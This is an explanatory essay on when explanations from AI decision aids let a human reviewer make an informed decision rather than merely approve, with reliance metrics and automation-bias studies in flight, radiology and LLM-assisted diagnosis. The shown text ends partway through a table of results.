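# When an AI's explanation lets a person decide, and when it only lets them approve

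## The difference between having an explanation and being able to use it

Hospitals, banks, public offices and software firms use AI systems that recommend something, such as a diagnosis, a refusal of credit or a change to a program, and leave a person to approve it. The decision-maker is the person with authority to accept, change or reject the recommendation. Many of these systems also display an explanation, which here means anything that appears with a recommendation to account for it, from a single percentage to several paragraphs. People usually hope the explanation will help the decision-maker catch the system's mistakes, but whether it does also depends on many other things.

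Suppose a doctor in an emergency department has about two minutes to review a scan of a patient's head. An AI tool has found no bleeding and recommended discharge, with a paragraph of reasons below the recommendation. She knows the tool is usually right, say in 95 cases out of 100, and she signs the discharge.

The doctor is qualified, has the right to refuse, and can read the tool's reasons on the screen. But if she would also have signed a wrong recommendation with an equally fluent explanation, she made a ratifying decision, meaning she would have approved whatever the tool recommended. In an informed decision, her acceptance depends on the merits of the case, so she would probably have rejected a bad recommendation. Her record won't show which kind of decision she made, because a doctor who signs everything this tool proposes is right 95 times in 100 and can be distinguished from a careful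 doctor only in the other five cases.

The two minutes are invented, but the setting is plausible. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar one, in which clinicians make time-critical decisions using a tool that highlights suspect regions in a head scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. They count the time available for reviewing the tool's output as a feature of the oversight arrangement itself. On their account, a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have the control to do it.

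### A property of the screen and a property of the situation

The doctor's tool has formal transparency, which means that information about the system or its output is available, whether or not anyone can use it. Functional intelligibility is a stronger condition. It holds when a particular person, with the knowledge, time and attention they have, can use what they see to tell good recommendations from bad ones. An auditor can establish formal transparency by looking at the screen, but to establish functional intelligibility, the auditor also has to consider who is using the tool, what that person is deciding and how much time they have.

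Whether a person can use an explanation depends heavily on what that person already knows. An explanation of a loan refusal might list the applicant's ratio of debt to income, the age of her oldest account and her number of recent credit applications, each with a weight. A credit analyst may notice that the recent applications all came from one week of shopping around for a mortgage, and that the model has probably weighted them wrongly. A clerk who has never learned what those quantities predict can read the same explanation in full and be no better able to object.

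Whether an explanation is enough also depends on the decision. A coloured patch on a scan may be enough for a doctor deciding whether to look at that region again, but far from enough for one deciding whether to send the patient home. People seem to expect more as the stakes rise. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) asked a panel of 29 how much transparency they would require before adopting a system, and the requirement rose steadily from informing a patient to informing a clinician, triage, diagnosis and finally treatment. The panel was self-selected, so its answers give no estimate for any wider population. The indicators of transparency it named most often included where the information came from, whether AI had been involved and whether a human had reviewed the result. A system can disclose most of these things and still leave a reviewer unable to check the result.

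Using an explanation also takes time and attention. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written largely with military operations in mind, distinguishes a display that helps an operator follow what a system is doing now from an explanation that gives the reasons for its past output. The committee thought that people generally can't absorb long explanations when their workload is high, and that these belong in quieter periods, before a decision or in a review afterwards. So a developer who adds three more paragraphs to the doctor's screen increases formal transparency but may well reduce functional intelligibility, because the sentence the doctor needs is harder to find in two minutes.

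### What can appear on the screen

Six kinds of explanation recur in experiments on AI advice. They differ in what information they give the reader and how the system produces it.

| Kind | What the doctor might see | How the system produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Bleeding: 4%" | The model computes a number for each possible answer. Developers may rescale the numbers to match how often the model was right on past cases. |
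| Heat map | Colours over parts of the scan | A program estimates how strongly each region affected the output, for example by covering regions one at a time and running the model again. |
| Feature weights | Age, blood pressure and medication, each with a plus or minus value | In a simple scoring model the weights are part of the model. For a complex model, a separate procedure varies the inputs and estimates what each contributed. |
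| Similar cases | Three earlier scans with their confirmed diagnoses | The system searches its stored cases for the ones nearest to the present case on some numerical measure of likeness. |
| Sources | Links to a guideline and to the patient's record | A search component retrieves documents for a language model to draw on, or the model attaches references to its text. |
| Written rationale | The paragraph of reasons | A language model generates the text, either before it gives the recommendation or afterwards. |

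Some explanations come straight from the model, and others come from a second process that runs after it. *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025), a literature review, uses a common division between models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees and linear regression, and models that need explanations after the fact. Early medical systems belonged to the first group. The National Academies cite MYCIN, a rule-based program whose explanation was essentially a trace of the rules it had applied. A modern neural network has no such list of rules to print, and a written rationale in particular can be plausible without describing the computation that led to the answer. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output.

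*Visible Reasoning* (2026), by employees of Amazon Web Services, describes a display that ranks the tools a language model used by their influence on its answer, and lets the user exclude one and run the request again. The developers removed tools and confirmed that the answer depended on them as the ranking implied, which is evidence that the ranking is faithful. They also reported 92% approval among 50 participants, but this is weaker evidence, because people can like a display that doesn't help them spot a bad recommendation.

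### Why an uninformed approver follows the adviser

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 economics paper by Aghion and Tirole, describes something close to the doctor's position. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include shareholders with little control over their board and top executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

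In their model a principal, such as a boss or a board, has the right to choose among projects, and an agent looks into the projects and proposes one. The principal's favourite project is worth $B$ to her. The agent proposes his own favourite, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests coincide. The agent finds out what the projects are worth with probability $e$. The principal finds out with probability $E$, and pays a cost $g(E)$ in time and effort that rises ever more steeply. Her expected payoff is

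$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

The first term covers the case in which she is informed and chooses for herself. The second covers the case in which she knows nothing and the agent knows everything. She then approves his proposal, because overruling him would mean choosing blindly and probably doing worse, so he has the real authority even though she keeps the right to overrule him.

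How hard should she try to become informed? Her best choice satisfies

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g'(E),$$

so she investigates up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it gains her. If the agent is always informed ($e = 1$) and $\alpha$ is 0.6, being informed herself is worth $0.4B$. If $\alpha$ is 0.95 it is worth only $0.05B$. The better the adviser, the less a check is worth and the fewer checks a sensible principal makes. Overload pushes the same way by raising the cost of effort, and so does urgency. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved, by which time they usually have to accept it.

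Under this model, therefore, a person can rubber-stamp a recommendation without being lazy or showing automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A doctor with a good tool and a full waiting room may be acting quite reasonably when she signs, even though she is deciding very little.

In the model, the principal's position also depends on whether the information she receives is hard or soft. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it immediately and without effort, and soft if the other party can't verify it and has to treat it as a suggestion. In the basic set-up, an uninformed principal approves the proposal either way, since even the agent's favourite project does her some good. They then add a project that would harm her. If information is hard, she can refuse to approve anything until the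 agent has shown that his proposal is not the harmful one. This restores her authority, at least as a veto, although she still could not have found the best project alone. By this standard, a paragraph that the doctor can't verify is soft information, however detailed it is. A pointer to one slice of the scan, where she can see for herself whether there is blood, is much closer to hard information.

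The analogy has limits. The agent in the model has interests of his own, and much of the paper is about how the prospect of being overruled reduces his initiative. A diagnostic tool has no such interests, and its bad recommendations come from errors or from a mismatch between what its developers trained it to do and what the patient needs. In the model, a principal who succeeds in informing herself learns everything, while a doctor who looks again at a scan may still misread it.

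### What makes disclosed information usable

Scientists had the same problem with research data. In response to demands for open data, the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) observed that disclosure alone has very little value, and called for "intelligent openness". Data should be accessible, so that people can readily find it, and intelligible to those who want to scrutinise it. It should also be assessable, so that recipients can judge what sort of claim is being made and how competent and disinterested its makers are, and usable, which at a minimum means that other scientists can reuse it.

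The doctor's paragraph is accessible, and probably intelligible to her, since it uses the language of her profession. It is less likely to be assessable, because the screen doesn't show how often the tool misses small bleeds in patients of this age, or who tested it. It is usable for her purpose only if it gives her something she can do in her two minutes.

The Royal Society also insisted that intelligibility depends on the audience, since even a specialist may not understand what a specialist in another field can. A regulator of clinical trials has well-defined rules about the data it needs from an applicant. Supplying the same data to a patient support group is much harder, because somebody has to find out what the group wants to know. In *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a post on a UK government blog, a member of the study group estimated that preparing data properly costs between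 1 and 10% of research funding, and thought that large-scale disclosure usually could not meet the four criteria.

Assessability gives people a second way to make an informed decision, without following the system's reasoning. Most people can't evaluate the evidence in a cosmology paper, and the Royal Society accepts that they must rely on what they can judge about scientific practice, including peer review. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a tool does badly on scans with motion blur, and can see that this scan is blurred, has good grounds to distrust the recommendation without understanding the rationale. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, makes a similar argument about company boards. An approver may be fairly well placed to judge an opaque system's recommendation if she gets usable evidence of the system's validity and limits. She may be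 badly placed even with an explainable system if the caveats are dropped before the recommendation reaches the board. Hill's argument is theoretical and has no data, but it is a useful warning that explainability isn't the whole problem.

### What the approver needs besides information

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have in order to serve it. They arrive at four conditions, which they hold to be individually necessary and together sufficient:

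- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. They need not know everything.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
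- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

In this scheme, explanations are one aid to epistemic access, alongside training and expertise in the field. They do not directly help with the other three. If the doctor must file a report whenever she overrides the tool, and she doubts that she could justify herself in it, she may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe this effect of accountability, and improving the explanation would not remove it.

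The conditions can also affect one another. In an experiment with a simulated oversight task, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These are self-reports, so the participants' actual knowledge may have differed less. Still, they fit the common-sense idea that people have little reason to study an outcome they can't change.

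Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because an overseer of a factory robot and an overseer of university admissions need different knowledge and different powers. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree for similar reasons. Functional intelligibility is also a matter of degree, since a doctor may be able to catch gross errors but not subtle ones.

### Other names for the idea, and the steps in between

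"Functional intelligibility" is a working label for an idea that goes by several names. David Heald's chapter *Varieties of Transparency* contrasts nominal with effective transparency. In its principles for explainable AI, NIST (2021), the US standards institute, separates "explanation", which means that a system should supply reasons, from "meaningful", which means that individual users should be able to understand them. It lists the accuracy of the explanation, or faithfulness, as a further principle. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) uses the term "meaningful transparency", and Hill describes a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds a commitment requires and the grounds the person authorising it can access and challenge.

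These terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. A user can understand an explanation, as NIST asks, and still be unable to tell from it whether the recommendation is right. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) is closer to the meaning that matters for the doctor. It counts human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation.

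An explanation makes the doctor's signature an informed decision only if four things happen. She has to read at least the part that bears on this patient. She has to be able to check it against something other than the tool's own output, in the time she has. She has to judge what she finds, which takes knowledge of medicine and some knowledge of how the tool fails. And she has to be able to act on that judgement, under a procedure and an employer that will accept a refusal. Because all four steps are needed, even if each succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole process would succeed only about two times in three.

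## How to measure whether a decision was informed

If a doctor's discharge decisions are informed, she will reject an AI's wrong recommendations more often than its right ones. A hospital can check this only over many cases, because a single discharge involves only one recommendation.

Each case ends in one of four ways:

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
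| The person accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) calls the same four outcomes correct adherence, detrimental adherence, corrective overriding and detrimental overriding. Filling in the table requires knowing which recommendations were right. For a head scan, a later scan or the patient's recovery will often show this. Loans are harder, because a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. This is one reason to rely on experiments, in which the researchers know the answers in advance.

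### Three reviewers with the same tool

Suppose three reviewers judge whether each of the same 100 scans shows bleeding, yes or no. Their AI tool is right on 80 of them. Reviewer A accepts every recommendation. Reviewer B rejects 10 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Reviewer C rejects a fifth at random, on average 16 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones. Since there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer.

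| Reviewer | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| B | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 68% |

A manager who looks only at accuracy can't tell A, who may never open a scan, from B, who catches half of the tool's errors. A manager who looks only at agreement can't tell B from C, who might as well be choosing at random when to agree with the tool. If the manager has both figures and the tool's accuracy, she can work out all four counts, but only because these are yes/no questions. With more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still be wrong.

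Accuracy also weights the two kinds of error equally. If accepting a wrong recommendation counts as three errors and rejecting a right one counts as one, A's total is 60, B's is 40 and C's is 64. A and B are then no longer tied, and A does only slightly better than C, who decides by rolling dice.

### Discrimination and readiness to reject

Unlike C, B has discrimination, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. This ability is separate from how readily one accepts recommendations in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, provides a standard measure of discrimination.

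The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but the two sets overlap, because some right recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer rejects a recommendation when her suspicion passes a threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. Her discrimination, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong recommendations arouse and the average that right ones arouse, in units of standard deviation. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both sets, then

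$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong recommendations rejected}) - z(\text{share of right recommendations rejected}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. B rejects half of the wrong recommendations and an eighth of the right ones, so her $d'$ is $z(0.5) - z(0.125) = 0 + 1.15 = 1.15$. This means that if someone showed her one right and one wrong recommendation, she would find the wrong one more suspicious about 79% of the time. C rejects a fifth of each, so his $d'$ is 0.

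B could change her criterion without changing her $d'$. If she demanded stronger grounds before rejecting anything, she would reject less often, but her $d'$ would stay at 1.15. She should do this if she wanted only to maximise her accuracy. She would then reject about 3 of the right recommendations and 5 of the wrong ones and score 82%. So when a tool is usually right, even fairly good discrimination adds only about two points of accuracy over accepting everything, and a reviewer gains those points by letting more errors through. Under the three-to-one costs above, the change would be a mistake because it would raise her total cost from 40 to about 48. The best criterion therefore depends on the relative costs of the two kinds of error.

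A rejected nothing, so both of her proportions are zero, and her $d'$ is undefined because $z(0)$ is minus infinity. Her record doesn't show whether she can't distinguish good recommendations from bad, or notices the bad ones and signs anyway because her employer punishes refusals. Analysts sometimes avoid the infinity by adding half a case to each count, but this would give A a $d'$ of about 0.5 purely because there were fewer wrong recommendations than right ones. It would be better to collect more information, for instance by asking her how confident she is each time she accepts. If her confidence drops when the tool is wrong, she can distinguish good recommendations from bad but isn't acting on it.

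Even B's figure is rough, because the sample contains only 20 wrong recommendations. Her true $d'$ could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.8. A hospital whose tool is right 95 times in 100 would need to follow up 400 scans to collect 20 errors.

### What the person thought before seeing the advice

B accepted 10 wrong recommendations. In each case, she may have misread the scan herself and then seen the tool confirm her mistake, or she may have read it correctly and then switched to the tool's wrong answer. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know what she thought before she saw the recommendation.

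Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use a commit-first order, in which the person records a judgement, then sees the AI's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. They set aside the cases in which the first judgement and the recommendation agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

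$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both. Suppose B's first answers had come out like this:

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| B right at first | 55, all of which she keeps | 15, of which she keeps 10 and gives up 5 |
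| B wrong at first | 25, of which she corrects 15 | 5, all of which she keeps |

Her relative AI reliance is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 10 out of 15, or 67%. In the 20 cases the tool got wrong, she switched from the right answer to the tool's answer five times and started with the same wrong answer as the tool another five times. If she had been right at first in only 10 of those 20 cases, and had kept all 10 answers, her final record would be the same but her relative self-reliance would be 100%. Her problem would then be her skill at reading scans rather than deference to the tool, so a better explanation of the tool's reasoning might do little to help.

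B's first answers were right in 70 cases, and her answers with the tool are right in 80. She gained this accuracy by accepting the tool's recommendations more readily, without getting better at telling when they are wrong. If she had submitted her first answers, she would have departed from 15 of the wrong recommendations and 25 of the right ones. That gives a $d'$ of 1.16, compared with 1.15 when she uses the tool. Mishra and colleagues note that a team can gain the same accuracy by adopting correct advice more often or by discriminating better. In their experiment on pricing used cars, a more detailed display raised adherence without improving discrimination.

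Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because an intervention can improve one while worsening the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A researcher who measured only relative AI reliance, or how often people took good advice, would have recommended the examples and missed the drop in self-reliance.

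Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that recording a first judgement can reduce the overreliance that the researcher wants to measure, because people who have already answered a question have done some thinking they might otherwise have skipped, and may also cling to their answer. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, separated the two judgements further. The 52 participants whose data he analysed diagnosed a set of artificial X-rays without help, then saw the same X-rays in a different order with the AI's advice. In pilot studies, people did not notice the repetition. This probably makes people cling less to their first answers, although their readings may drift between rounds for reasons unrelated to the advice. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest predicting each person's unaided answer from the answers of people who worked alone, which leaves the task unchanged but replaces an observation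 with an estimate.

### Comparison with an ideal user of the same information

A hospital can't use any of these measures to find out how well B could have done. If the tool's errors have no pattern that a person could detect, nobody can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, and the best policy is to accept all of them or none. In that case, it would be unfair to blame B for missing the errors.

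In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare the person with an ideal user who has the same information: the case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation. The ideal user doesn't know which answer is right, but she knows how likely each is to be right given this information, and she always picks the more likely one.

Their method uses four quantities, each an average payoff, so that it can take the costs of different errors into account:

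- $R_0$, the baseline, is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person's first answer, whichever is higher.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the payoff of the ideal user.
- $R_m$ is the payoff of an ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does when the two disagree, but can choose in which cases.
- $P$ is the payoff the real person achieved.

The most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources is $\Delta = R - R_0$. Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

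$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - P}{\Delta}.$$

The person suffers reliance loss by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss by following it in the wrong cases.

B's record can illustrate this, with one point for each right answer. She and the tool initially disagreed on 40 scans. Suppose 20 of those were sharp, and the tool was right on 18 of them and B on 2. The other 20 were blurred, and the tool was right on 7 of them and B on 13. An ideal user would notice the blur, follow the tool on the sharp scans and B's reading on the blurred ones, and get 31 of the 40 right. Adding the 55 scans that B and the tool both got right from the start would bring her score to 86. The baseline is the tool's own score of 80, so an ideal user could gain 6 points.

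B gained none of them. She followed the tool in 20 of the 40 disagreements, just as often as the ideal user, so her reliance loss is zero and her whole shortfall is discrimination loss. She needs to know that the tool does badly on blurred scans; telling her to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not help. If A had made the same first judgements and then accepted everything, she would also have scored 80, but her shortfall would be entirely reliance loss. Her discrimination loss would be zero because she never chose which cases to follow the AI on, so it would not be evidence that she can tell when the AI is right.

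When Guo and colleagues applied the method to published data, it changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from their judgement. In an experiment like that, people and AI together can hardly do better than the AI alone, whatever explanations the researchers provide.

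Guo and colleagues also use "over-reliance" differently from the table of four outcomes, to mean following the AI more often than the ideal user would. If a doctor accepts a recommendation that was 95% likely to be right and it turns out to be wrong, she made a sensible decision and was unlucky. She still counts as overrelying in the table. That label is harmless as a description of what happened, but it would be a poor basis for disciplining her.

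In this framework, the ideal user gains nothing from an explanation, because a program computes it from the case and the model's output, and she has already extracted everything useful from both. An explanation can help only someone who falls short of this ideal, by drawing attention to something she would have missed or saving her the time to find it. This seems right for explanations in general, and it means that researchers have to test them on people.

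The framework needs a lot of data, including a first judgement and an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right on each kind of case. It also treats the decision as a choice between two answers. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, nobody can directly observe how likely the AI is to be right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate one estimate that overstates how well an ideal user could do and a more cautious one that groups similar cases. Their conclusions held under both.

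### Why it isn't enough to ask people

The doctor's answers about whether she trusts the tool, likes its explanations and feels she understands them are a poor guide to her behaviour, although asking her is much easier than measuring it. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants with explanations rated their trust at 4.40 on a seven-point scale and those without at 4.45, but their relative AI reliance was 39% and 30% respectively. Johnson found the same median trust rating in high-stakes and low-stakes groups, although the high-stakes group accepted more wrong advice.

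Questions about reliance itself do somewhat better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it, which accounts for only 18% of the variation. But how often people follow the AI is a measure of agreement, and A would get a perfect score on it. Even a perfect self-report of reliance would not show whether the person relied on the AI in the right cases.

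A person's sense of understanding is also a poor guide to whether they can spot a wrong recommendation, and so are some objective tests of understanding. Researchers sometimes use a proxy task, such as asking people to predict from the explanation what the AI will recommend. The doctor might learn to predict accurately when the tool will report no bleeding and still not know whether the patient is bleeding. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) warns about both kinds of measure.

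Self-reports can still reveal that clinicians hate a display, which matters because they will stop looking at it. They can also reveal that a reviewer felt unable to refuse, which her accept and reject decisions could not show.

### What researchers measure in practice

Most research on explainable AI doesn't involve testing people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a technique, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, described some form of human study. The keyword search may have missed some studies, and some of the 18,254 papers presumably make no claim about human users. But the count uses a broad definition of a human study, which even a questionnaire about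 satisfaction could meet.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed the field's more careful studies. They included only peer-reviewed experiments on AI-assisted decisions since 2018 that objectively measured whether people relied on the AI appropriately, and found 22 studies. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 underreliance. The review does not list $d'$ among the measures. In 20 studies, at least one experiment recorded people's own judgement before they saw the AI's recommendation, so the evidence comes mostly from people who had already committed to an answer. The doctor sees the recommendation first and may well defer more than they did. Twenty of the 22 studies also relied on lay participants, mostly crowd-workers, and Raees and Papangelis note that nearly all the measures assume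 a fixed right answer, which the output of a generative model often lacks.

Researchers don't agree on how to calculate overreliance either. Johnson measures how often the person's final answer was wrong after a wrong recommendation, which for B is 10 times out of 20, or 50%. Schemmer and colleagues count overreliance only where she gave up a right answer, which she did in 5 cases out of 15, or 33%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 5 cases by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 12.5%.

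## Why people follow wrong recommendations

Counts of overreliance don't show why a person accepted a wrong recommendation. A doctor who follows a tool's advice and discharges a patient with a bleed may not have opened the scan, may have looked and missed the bleed, or may have noticed something odd and decided that the tool was probably right. The last case is not necessarily automation bias, because a tool that is right 95 times in 100 is often worth following against one's own impression.

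Research on automation bias distinguishes two errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it or despite contradicting information, as when a tool marks a harmless shadow on a scan as a bleed and the doctor orders treatment. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when an alarm for bleeds fails to go off and the doctor therefore never looks at the scan. The two overlap when a tool gives an answer on every case, because a doctor who accepts a wrong "no bleeding" both follows bad advice and misses a bleed the tool did not flag. Overreliance includes errors of commission, but not omissions in which the tool made no recommendation.

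### The flight simulator experiments

Psychologists working with NASA developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the monitoring in cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared two groups doing a simulated flight task, one with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and one without. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

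The participants were 80 undergraduates. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on a map. There were 100 of these events. Half the participants also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it missed 6 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The experimenters had told these participants that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

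Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for participants without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it 65% of the time. Only one participant followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about cockpit design. But the aid also helped, as the average numbers of correct responses show:

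| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is the total minus the other two entries.) With the aid, participants gave 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. Someone who looked only at the totals would want to keep the aid, and might be right to, unless the unannounced events were the ones that cause plane crashes.

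Participants followed most of the aid's mistakes even though they underrated its accuracy. On average they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the real figure was 94%, so trusting the aid too much doesn't easily explain their errors. Participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But there were 39 participants, and they answered the questionnaire at the end, so it's hard to know whether the attitude caused the errors.

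Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. A second crew member who helped monitor the instruments made no significant difference to either kind of error. Neither did the word "Verify" next to each instruction, or training that told participants they must verify everything. Training that described the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but had no significant effect on errors of omission.

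### Where attention goes

People could make errors of commission because they never look at the other instruments, or because they look but give them less weight than the computer. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained the errors mainly in terms of attention. They linked automation bias to complacency, in which people monitor an automated system poorly while doing other tasks. They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. I think "prevent" is the right word, but training can still reduce the bias, since Skitka's training removed about a third of the errors of commission.

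On this account, the doctor follows the tool without ever deciding to trust it. She has other patients, and because the tool has flagged nothing, she turns her attention to whatever seems to need it more. Her skill at reading scans doesn't help if she isn't looking at the scan. This would also explain how participants could underrate the aid and still follow it, since their opinion of its reliability wouldn't affect what they did when they weren't thinking about it.

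Participants with the aid did not track the target significantly better than those without it, and they reported putting in just as much effort. So any attention they saved for the joystick by not checking the gauges didn't measurably improve their main task.

### Planted errors in medical advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT-4o. The 44 participants worked at several medical institutions in Pakistan and had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in graded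 the doctors' reasoning, including the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while doctors whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

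These averages include cases in which the advice was fine. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the doctors in the second group must have been right on about 62% of the cases with errors, so they were far from approving everything. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on a doctor who reads a wrong recommendation may be larger than the averages suggest.

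A more serious problem is that no group worked without AI. If these doctors would have diagnosed 62% of the altered cases correctly on their own, the wrong advice did no harm, and the whole gap is the benefit that the other group got from good advice. If they would have diagnosed 90% correctly on their own, the whole gap is harm. Their accuracy without AI would probably have been somewhere in between, but the trial can't show where.

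Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and showed them a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

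This comparison is also between good and bad advice. But losing good advice can hardly explain the whole drop, because then the less experienced radiologists would be able to grade only a fifth of these mammograms correctly by themselves. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

A doctor who is unsure can decline to decide and ask a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, that a language model would almost always get wrong. Participants could decline any question, and in some groups they gained ten cents for a right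 answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

The table gives the share of questions that participants declined:

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from a live model | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | On request, prerecorded | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | On request, prerecorded | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
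| 3 | On request, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
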